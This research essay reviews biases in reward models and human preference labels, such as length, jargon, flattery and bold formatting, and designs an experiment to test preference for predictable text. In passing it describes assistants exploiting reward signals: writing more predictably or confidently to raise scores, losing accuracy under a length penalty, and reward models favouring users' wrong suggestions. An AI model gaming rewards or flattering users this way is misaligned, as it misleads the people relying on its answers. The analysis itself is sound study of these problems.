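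All five reward models failed this test, in different directions. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, from 2023, chose the concise correct solution 49.5% of the time and the verbose one 83.7% of the time. Because it did no better than chance on concise solutions, the higher figure reflects length. AllenAI's newer Llama-based model chose the concise correct solution 81.2% of the time but the verbose one only 56.2%. Several other recent models also penalised verbosity. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers who overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers.

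This reversal is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for predictable text. The expanded solutions probably had lower average surprisal, because they were longer and because a language model was elaborating on its own work, yet the newer reward models scored them lower. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment did not measure surprisal and the expansion may have introduced mistakes to which a good reward model should give lower scores.

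### Jargon

People rejected the jargon version in about four out of five pairs, as the effort account predicts. But difficulty understanding the jargon explains this better than the extra milliseconds of reading time. The questions came from ordinary Chatbot Arena users, while the rewriting instructions asked for text suited to "a technically proficient audience". A reader who doesn't know the term "adipocyte lipolysis" learns nothing from being told that exercise promotes it.

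In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found instead that crowdworkers rated complex answers slightly higher for quality than answers written without instructions about complexity. Language models had been told to write the complex answers with long words and technical terms, and to write other answers simply, as if talking to a child. Across all the answers, ratings of complexity and quality had a correlation of 0.53.

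*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrote existing answers, so the jargon added little, whereas Hosking and colleagues had the models write new answers. When the three researchers checked a sample of these themselves, the complex answers contained fewer factual errors. People may therefore dislike needless jargon but still associate difficult language with good answers, often correctly. The dislike of needless jargon also fits Oppenheimer's essays, where the long synonyms added no substance.

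Reward models seem to have learned the association but not people's dislike of jargon. They chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. If their choices were unrelated to people's, they would disagree about 48.5% of the time (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209), so a reward model's preference was no useful guide to which answer people preferred.

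Reward models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. The researchers examined 2,500 Skywork pairs, and when only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. The paper treats these labels as human, though Skywork's data also include AI labels. Jargon often accompanies real expertise in ordinary answers, so a reward model that cannot fully judge the expertise may give credit to the jargon, in which case training would be exaggerating a weak cue.

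Whatever the cause, these four reward models either lacked a strong preference for predictable words or had another preference that cancelled it out.

### Vagueness and flattery

General statements such as "exercise supports health" use common words and make weak claims, so they should be easier to predict than specific claims about visceral fat and inflammation. The effort account therefore suggests that people might favour vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people preferred the specific ones, but the judges were three of the researchers, and the questions were about their own field, language technology. Experts can read technical detail easily and are more likely to notice its absence, so their judgments don't show what a casual reader would choose.

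The reward models favoured the vague versions about 61% of the time, which looks more like a preference for predictable text. However, the rewriting also changed the layout. The paper's example of a vague answer covers eight labelled topics, from "Objective and Significance" to "Prospective Trajectories", while the specific answer has no labels. The same reward models favoured structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, so they may have been responding to the headings. Phrases like "prospective trajectories" are also not especially easy to predict.

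The three AI judges in the study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers much more than people did, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a "concreteness bias" towards answers with numbers, citations and complex terminology. A judge could have both biases if it rewards answers for seeming comprehensive and for seeming authoritative. A preference for low surprisal cannot explain both, because numbers and names are among the hardest words to predict.

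Flattery is a useful test of whether reading effort causes these biases. To produce flattering answers, GPT-4o was told to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, and words that repeat the prompt have low surprisal given the prompt. Yet people chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while the AI judges, which reading effort cannot affect, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

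Fein and colleagues tested a narrower kind of agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had answered correctly. The five reward models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. An answer is much more predictable once the user has proposed it, so a preference for predictable text inherited from the base model could produce this result. But two of the reward models, from AllenAI and Skywork, were both built on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and they favored the user's wrong answer 58% and 31% of the time, respectively. Their training must account for much of that difference.

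### Lists, headings and bold text

People and reward models agree most closely about structure. In the rewritten pairs, both usually favoured the more structured answer, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 13% to 15% of cases. In the Skywork training data, when only one answer in a pair had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time.

There are at least three possible reasons for this preference. Lists and headings may help readers find the main points, which would save them effort. They may lower average surprisal, since the number 3 is easy to predict after items 1 and 2. They may also suggest that the writer took care. We cannot separate these explanations using the rewritten pairs.

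Bold text helps narrow down the possible explanations because it changes no words. A person sees heavier type, while a reward model receives the same sentence with asterisks around part of it. Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs by taking answers that contained bold text and removing only the bold. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time, and ArmoRM, a leading reward model, preferred it 98% of the time. Easier wording cannot explain these preferences for bold, since only the asterisks differ. ArmoRM was almost neutral about lists, at 50.5%. Human choices in Chatbot Arena also lean towards bold text and lists, though less than GPT-4's do, and people may well find bold text easier to skim.

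A reward model can learn such a preference from very little biased data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted answer always marked as preferred. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
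|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted ones, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Assistants trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained on no biased pairs.

A slight lean towards predictable text in the labels need not have an equally dramatic effect. The added pairs were perfectly consistent, and the rest of the data contained no formatted answers that could contradict them. Surprisal, by contrast, differs in nearly every pair, and the less predictable answer wins many of them, so the training data contain plenty of evidence against a simple rule that predictable text is better.

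In the first row of the table, the reward model slightly favoured bold text, preferring it in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs, even though no training pair contained bold text. That result is only just outside the margin of error, but the reward model could plausibly have inherited a small preference from the Llama model it started from, which already used bold text heavily in its answers.

### Confident tone and grammar

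Hosking and colleagues provided early evidence that a confident tone distorts human judgments. They told models to answer in either an authoritative tone or a cautious, uncertain one. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

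Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. Assertiveness correlated with quality ratings at 0.68. This does not prove that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. But the comparison with the researchers' own checks does show that tone affected how many errors the crowdworkers noticed. One weakness of those checks is that the researchers knew what they were looking for.

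Reading effort explains little of the preference for confident writing, because a confident sentence is not obviously easier to read than a cautious one. The effort of checking facts is a more likely explanation. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators take shortcuts by relying on features they can see at a glance. They found that refusing to answer lowered overall ratings the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A refusal is easy to spot, but finding a factual error may take several minutes of research. Annotators may therefore be saving effort by not checking facts, rather than by choosing text that is quick to read.

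Later work found a similar bias in reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on plain answers and on the same answers beginning with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it.

The hedge is seven common words in a familiar order, so it probably lowers the average surprisal of a short answer. A reward model that favoured low surprisal per token should have scored the answer higher with the hedge. The penalty fits a preference for low total surprisal slightly better, since any extra words raise the total, but reward models that favour length in other tests can't have that preference in general. The penalty most likely arises because the models learned to treat a direct tone as a sign of a correct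 answer.

A preference for grammatical text fits the effort account well but is weak evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Grammatical mistakes are a fair reason to mark an answer down, and a wish to save effort would raise the ratings of short answers. AI assistants also now make few grammatical errors. Hosking and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the outputs they tested in 2023, too few to affect the overall ratings.

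### Would existing corrections remove a surprisal preference?

Researchers have developed many ways to correct biases in reward models. If a preference for predictable text is part of a length or style bias, correcting that bias might also remove the preference, leave it in place, or strengthen it.

One method adds rewritten answers to the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. The reward model was then trained further to prefer the original chosen answer to this altered one, using 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, though results differed widely between features. Scores on the benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. The last column of the table is an inference from how each feature should affect surprisal,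 which the study did not measure.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval | Likely effect on a preference for predictable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | Weaker, if vague wording is more predictable |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | Stronger, because the model learns to reject rare words |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | Unclear |
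| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | Slightly weaker, because the model learns to reject echoed words |
| Lists and structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | Slightly weaker, if lists are more predictable |

Only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero, and these two corrections should push a surprisal preference in opposite directions. Because GPT-4o altered only the rejected answers, a reward model could also reduce its loss by learning to penalize GPT-4o's style, to which other language models tend to assign low surprisal. Deliberately removing a surprisal preference would require added pairs that match in content but differ in surprisal, with the more predictable answer preferred in half of them.

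Another method, Fein and colleagues' linear correction, removes a length direction built from the verbose and concise mathematics solutions. For the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy there fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-N sampling with 64 candidates, accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly with the correction, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

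Verbose and concise solutions differ in average surprisal as well as length, so removing the length direction might also remove part of a surprisal preference. The amount removed would depend on how much the two features overlap inside the model. The overlap may be small, since removing a length direction is designed to leave other features unchanged.

A correction that removes only the length term from a reward leaves any preference for predictable text in place. Suppose a reward contains 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.2 points for each standard deviation of predictability. Subtracting the length term doesn't change the 0.2 points or the gap in reward between two answers of equal length. An assistant in training can still raise its score by writing more predictably, though it can no longer do so by writing more.

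In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of shift with another pair of features. They trained a small Llama assistant by reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest penalty, each averaged over four repetitions.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
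|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training with a length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so the assistant had not simply lost its knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from leaving out useful reasoning to save tokens.

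A length penalty is the same for every token, predictable or not, so it would not directly remove a preference for predictable text. It could appear to, because shorter answers normally have higher average surprisal, and a researcher who looked only at that average might conclude that the assistant had stopped favouring predictable text.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that removed a reward model's bias from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which answers the assistant produces under the new reward. They illustrate the problem with a published length correction that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts. When comparing answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N sampling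 does, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

Newer methods correct several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, including length in characters and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns a direction for each feature on a list, such as length, confidence and flattery. For each new dataset, it estimates which features affect the scores most and adjusts the final scoring layer to reduce their influence.

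They tested this on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Before correction, five reward models agreed with people on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. Correcting several features raised agreement by 18 points on average. But these pairs exaggerate the problem because the researchers selected them to go against the usual preference. Penalising length and formatting indiscriminately would also raise agreement on them, so a fair test also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

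Liu and colleagues' method would be the easiest of those discussed here to adapt to surprisal. They supervise the length direction with word counts and with rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. The adapted version could use average surprisal instead of word counts, and rewrites that raise or lower surprisal instead of ones that change length. It would be harder to decide how much of the preference for predictable text to remove. Garbled and irrelevant text also has high surprisal, so a reward model with no such preference at all would judge answers less accurately.

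## How to test for a surprisal preference

More preference data of the usual kind would not settle whether people favour text because it is predictable. A proof in *BA-DPO* explains why. Suppose the more predictable answer wins 60% of comparisons, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. Predictable answers may be better by 0.41, or they may be no better and every annotator adds 0.41 for predictability. Both explanations predict the same votes, which can only show how much annotators' biases differ from one another. Researchers therefore have to establish by other means that the answers are equally good.

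A conclusive experiment needs matched pairs of answers, a measure of surprisal chosen in advance, and records of annotators' reading times and choices. It also needs reward models trained on labels with a known bias.

### Building the pairs

The two answers in a pair should state the same facts in the same layout and in about the same number of words. Several methods can make one answer less predictable, but each can also change something else about it. The examples use the question of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

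| Method | Less predictable version | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "because thinner air bears down less on its surface" | Register, emphasis and small details |
| Rarer synonyms | "because the air pressure is diminished" | Word length, formality and shades of meaning |
| Reordered clauses | The reason comes before the main statement | Emphasis, and how long readers wait for the main point |
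| Human-written alternative | Another person's answer to the question | Facts, length, spelling and care taken |

Paraphrasing usually preserves meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to reword 400 answers with as little overlap with the originals as possible. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the 400 as doubtful. The paraphrase the researchers rejected was for a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country. Such prompts are unsuitable for this test because their answers can't be reworded.

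A language model's paraphrase may not have higher surprisal than the original, because language models tend to choose likely words. Researchers should therefore measure the surprisal gap in each pair and drop the pairs that barely differ. But selecting the pairs with the widest measured gaps overstates the gap, because some of them are wide partly by chance. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* corrected for this by selecting pairs on one half of each story's tokens and measuring the gap on the other half, which lowered the average from 0.26 to 0.18 nats per token.

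A test should ideally vary surprisal in at least two ways, such as substituting rarer synonyms and reordering the text. Rarer synonyms also make an answer more formal, while reordering keeps nearly all the words but usually changes surprisal less. If people preferred the predictable version under both methods, formality alone could not be the reason.

People who don't know which version is which should then check specific qualities of every answer against a standard fixed in advance, such as whether each fact survived and whether the grammar is correct. They shouldn't give an overall quality rating, because raters who like predictable text would mark down the less predictable version, and the researchers would then discard the pairs that reveal the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini's less predictable stories failed such a check, but a model with only 7 billion parameters wrote them. A much stronger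 model or a professional writer should do better.

### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites an answer also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. GPT-4o, for example, corrects nearly all typos even when told to change only the sentiment. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the intended change and the corrections.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. To test for a surprisal preference, the model would make an answer less predictable, then rewrite the result to make it predictable again. The researcher would discard the original and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites have passed through the same model, so its corrections should cancel out.

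Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but errors do lower it. One review scored −7.6 with its errors, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many errors the reviews contained, while the simpler estimates moved further from zero as the number of errors rose.

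When Reber and colleagues applied the correction to leading reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the same method to build its pairs. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the intended change. Rewriting to change surprisal may well violate the first assumption. A model that makes an answer less predictable may also make it pompous or lose a detail, and a model that makes it more predictable may drift towards its own default style. Double rewriting cancels changes that occur in both directions, such as corrected typing errors, but not pomposity that appears in only one.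 It therefore can't replace the blind quality check.

### Measuring surprisal

The reader model should be given the prompt before the answer, as the annotator is. This matters most for short texts. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's data, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token without the prompt.

The reader model should also come from a different family from both the model that writes the answers and the reward model that scores them. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own base model. If the reader model shares a family with either, that preference could look like a general preference for predictable text.

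Two reader models are better than one. A small base model fits human reading times better, and a large one captures more factual knowledge. Researchers should name both before they collect any choices.

Researchers must also choose the units over which to average surprisal. Kiegeland and colleagues recommend choosing units that suit the question instead of defaulting to the model's tokens. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", for example, while a common linguistic standard splits it into "do" and "n't". Whole words make sense here, because splitting rare words into tokens would hide part of the difference in average surprisal that the rarer synonyms create.

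With these choices made, a regression can separate the parts of the surprisal profile:

log-odds(A beats B) = b₁ΔM + b₂Δ(M²) + b₃ΔV + b₄ΔP + b₅ΔL

M is the average surprisal of an answer's words, V is the standard deviation of their surprisal, P is the average surprisal of the most surprising 5% of them, and L is the logarithm of the answer's length. Δ means the value for answer A minus the value for answer B. If people simply prefer predictable text, b₁ is negative and b₂ is zero.

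The squared term detects a preference for moderate surprisal. It has to be the difference between the two answers' squared surprisals, not the square of the difference, which would be the same whichever answer came first. If b₁ is 1 and b₂ is −0.1, preference peaks at −b₁/(2b₂), or 5 bits per word. Finding such a peak requires answers on both sides of it, so each prompt should have low-, medium- and high-surprisal versions of the answer.

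The average, variation and peaks of surprisal normally rise together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The writer can weaken this correlation by putting all the rare words into one sentence in some answers and spreading them evenly in others.

### Recording reading and choices from the same people

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who did not supply the preference labels in their analysis. Two newer datasets record reading behaviour and choices from the same people, but neither study relates these data to surprisal.

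de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text on the screen so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and 300 took part in total. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 online workers as they questioned AI assistants. Reading behaviour raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55% to 64%.

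Both studies also show why total reading time is a poor measure of effort. Annotators in the blurred-text study skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. They went back to the chosen answer in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. People often seem to decide partway through, stop reading the answer they reject and return to the other to confirm their choice. In that case, the choice affects the reading time, not the other way round. Layout also affects reading time, since Chang and colleagues' workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

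A better procedure would show one answer at a time, in random order, and use only the first reading of each. The first answer shown gives the cleanest measurement, because the annotator has nothing to compare it with yet. Mouse-tracking would make the experiment affordable online, although it slows reading.

### Does reading time carry the effect?

If annotators prefer the predictable versions, the next step is to find out whether reading effort is the reason. Mediation analysis splits the total effect of surprisal on choice into a part that passes through reading time and a part that does not. A simple version estimates three quantities:

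- a: how much higher surprisal increases reading time
- b: how much longer reading time lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, with surprisal held fixed
- c′: how much higher surprisal lowers that chance when reading time stays the same

The product a × b estimates the indirect effect, which is the part of the effect that passes through reading time. To judge whether the product differs from zero, researchers resample the data thousands of times and recalculate it each time. *Punishment-related memory-guided attention*, a study of brain responses, used 10,000 resamples on data with repeated measurements from each person. Here the product only approximates the indirect effect, because a choice is a yes-or-no outcome.

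Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give a more general definition. Let Y(t, m) be the outcome when a person reads version t and takes time m, and let M(t) be the time that version t would take. The mediation effect is then

Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)).

The person reads the same version in both cases, but spends as long as the surprising version would take in one case and as long as the predictable version would take in the other. Nobody can observe both cases, so the estimate depends on assumptions.

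The main weakness is in b, because researchers can assign the versions at random but not the reading times. Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The experimenters wanted to know whether the reports changed tolerance for the rally by changing attitudes to public order. But a student's politics could influence both attitudes, and assigning the reports at random does not prevent that. In the same way, an annotator who knows little about a topic may read an answer slowly and also dislike it. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the dislike to the slow reading.

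A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to reduce the indirect effect to zero. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) develops one for this situation, where the treatment is random but the mediator is not. Researchers could also vary effort directly by showing randomly chosen answers in faint type, so that differences between annotators could not explain the effect of effort on their choices. However, reading faint type may not feel like reading awkward wording.

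There is also reason to expect a small indirect effect through reading time. A gap of 0.35 nats per token is about 0.66 bits per word, which adds about 2.5 milliseconds per word at Smith and Levy's slope. If the difference in reading time between two answers has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds per word, surprisal shifts it by a fortieth of a standard deviation. In Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' data, rejected answers took 0.20 standard deviations longer per word to read. Even if that link were entirely causal, a full standard deviation of extra time would lower an answer's chance of being preferred by about 10 percentage points, and a fortieth would lower it by a quarter of a point.

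Average reading time could therefore hardly explain a five-point preference. If effort is the cause, it probably acts through a few difficult spots that readers remember, so the analysis should include rereading within an answer. A separate group could also rate how easy each answer felt to read, without choosing between answers.

### How many pairs?

Suppose the true rate at which people choose the predictable version is 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs

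n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 independent pairs.

The number depends heavily on how far apart the versions are. The next table uses the typicality weight of 0.57 from HelpSteer.

| Gap in average surprisal (nats per token) | Predictable version wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 52.8% | about 2,420 |
| 0.35 | 55.0% | about 780 |
| 0.60 | 58.5% | about 270 |

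Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, because a quirk of the prompt can affect them all. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of pairs is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 raise the requirement from 780 pairs to about 1,020.

The same formula applies when several people judge each pair. De Langis and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each pair gets three votes and those votes correlate at about that level, the study needs 1,170 votes on 390 pairs. With one vote per pair, it needs 780 votes, a third fewer, but researchers have to write and check twice as many pairs.

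Showing that people have no preference takes more data. If the predictable version won exactly half of 780 pairs, the margin of error would be 3.5 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 pairs.

### Training reward models on labels with a known bias

Reward models can score the matched pairs as soon as the pairs are ready, and nobody has to be paid for each judgment. If the models preferred the predictable versions, the preference could come from biased labels, the base model or exaggeration during training, and researchers could not tell which from the scores alone. They can separate these causes by training reward models on artificial labels, because they know exactly what bias those labels contain.

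The training set would contain answers whose true quality a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. A simulated labeller's log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B would equal the gap in true quality plus α times the gap in average log-likelihood per token. Researchers would create three sets of labels, with α at 0, 0.5 and 1. If two answers were equally good but their average log-likelihoods differed by 0.4 nats per token, the labeller would prefer the more predictable one 50%, 55% and 60% of the time, respectively.

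*BA-DPO* planted biases in this way. It added signatures to AI answers and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain kinds of name, by about 1 point of log-odds on average. Before training, the assistant used the favoured and unfavoured signatures equally often. After ordinary DPO training, it gave the favoured one a probability of 0.96. The planted biases concerned both gender and race, and correcting for only one of them removed just part of that bias and left the other in place. Researchers testing surprisal should therefore include a run with a planted length preference and no surprisal preference. If the reward model still appears to favour predictable text, the measurement is not separating surprisal from length.

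After training, researchers regress the reward model's score gaps on the log-likelihood gaps in new matched pairs. The slope is the recovered weight on log-likelihood. If the reward model is overconfident, all its score gaps are too large, which inflates the slope. Researchers should therefore first rescale the scores so that the win rates they predict match those in held-out labels.

The more predictable answer should be the better one in exactly half of the training pairs that differ in quality. Otherwise the reward model could learn to use predictability as a sign of quality even when α is zero. Another run could restore the natural correlation between predictability and quality, and any increase in the recovered weight would measure how much training exaggerates the cue.

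To measure inheritance, researchers would train two base models on the same labels. Suppose the recovered weights came out like this:

| | Labels with α = 0 | Labels with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First base model | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Second base model | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Moving from unbiased to biased labels adds 1.0 to the weight for both base models, so they learn the planted bias accurately. The first base model contributes 0.2 more than the second. The weight of 0.1 in the second row is the most useful number, because unbiased labels cannot have caused it.

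Earlier experiments disagree about how much reward models inherit from their base models. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on two different preference collections, and the gap between the resulting reward models was similar for both collections. But *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), which tested whether reward models favour one prefix over another when the response stays the same, found that the base models had different preferences at first and that training made them similar. A preference for predictable text could follow either pattern. Because more data narrowed the gap in Christian and colleagues' experiments, the test should include training sets from about 10,000 to 100,000 pairs.

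### What each result would mean

With two reader models, five terms in the regression and several measures of reading, some combination will look significant by chance. Researchers should therefore decide how to interpret the possible results before they collect any data.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People prefer the predictable versions, and reading time carries part of the effect | Reading effort influences choices, if the sensitivity analysis also supports it |
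| People prefer the predictable versions, but reading time carries almost none of the effect | They like familiar wording for another reason, or feel a difficulty that reading times miss |
| Surprisal predicts choices only when it comes from the large reader model | Knowledge or familiarity with AI style matters more than effort |
| The squared term is negative, with a peak inside the tested range | People like moderate surprisal |
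| Only the peak term matters | A few awkward words do the damage, and average surprisal is the wrong measure |
| People's preference is within 2 points of zero, but reward models trained on human labels favour the predictable versions | The preference comes from the base model or from training |
| Reward models trained on balanced pairs with α = 0 favour the predictable versions | They inherited the preference from the base model |
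| The recovered weight rises faster than the planted one | Training exaggerates a bias in the labels |
| Neither people nor reward models prefer the predictable versions | The correlations in ordinary data came from quality, length or format |
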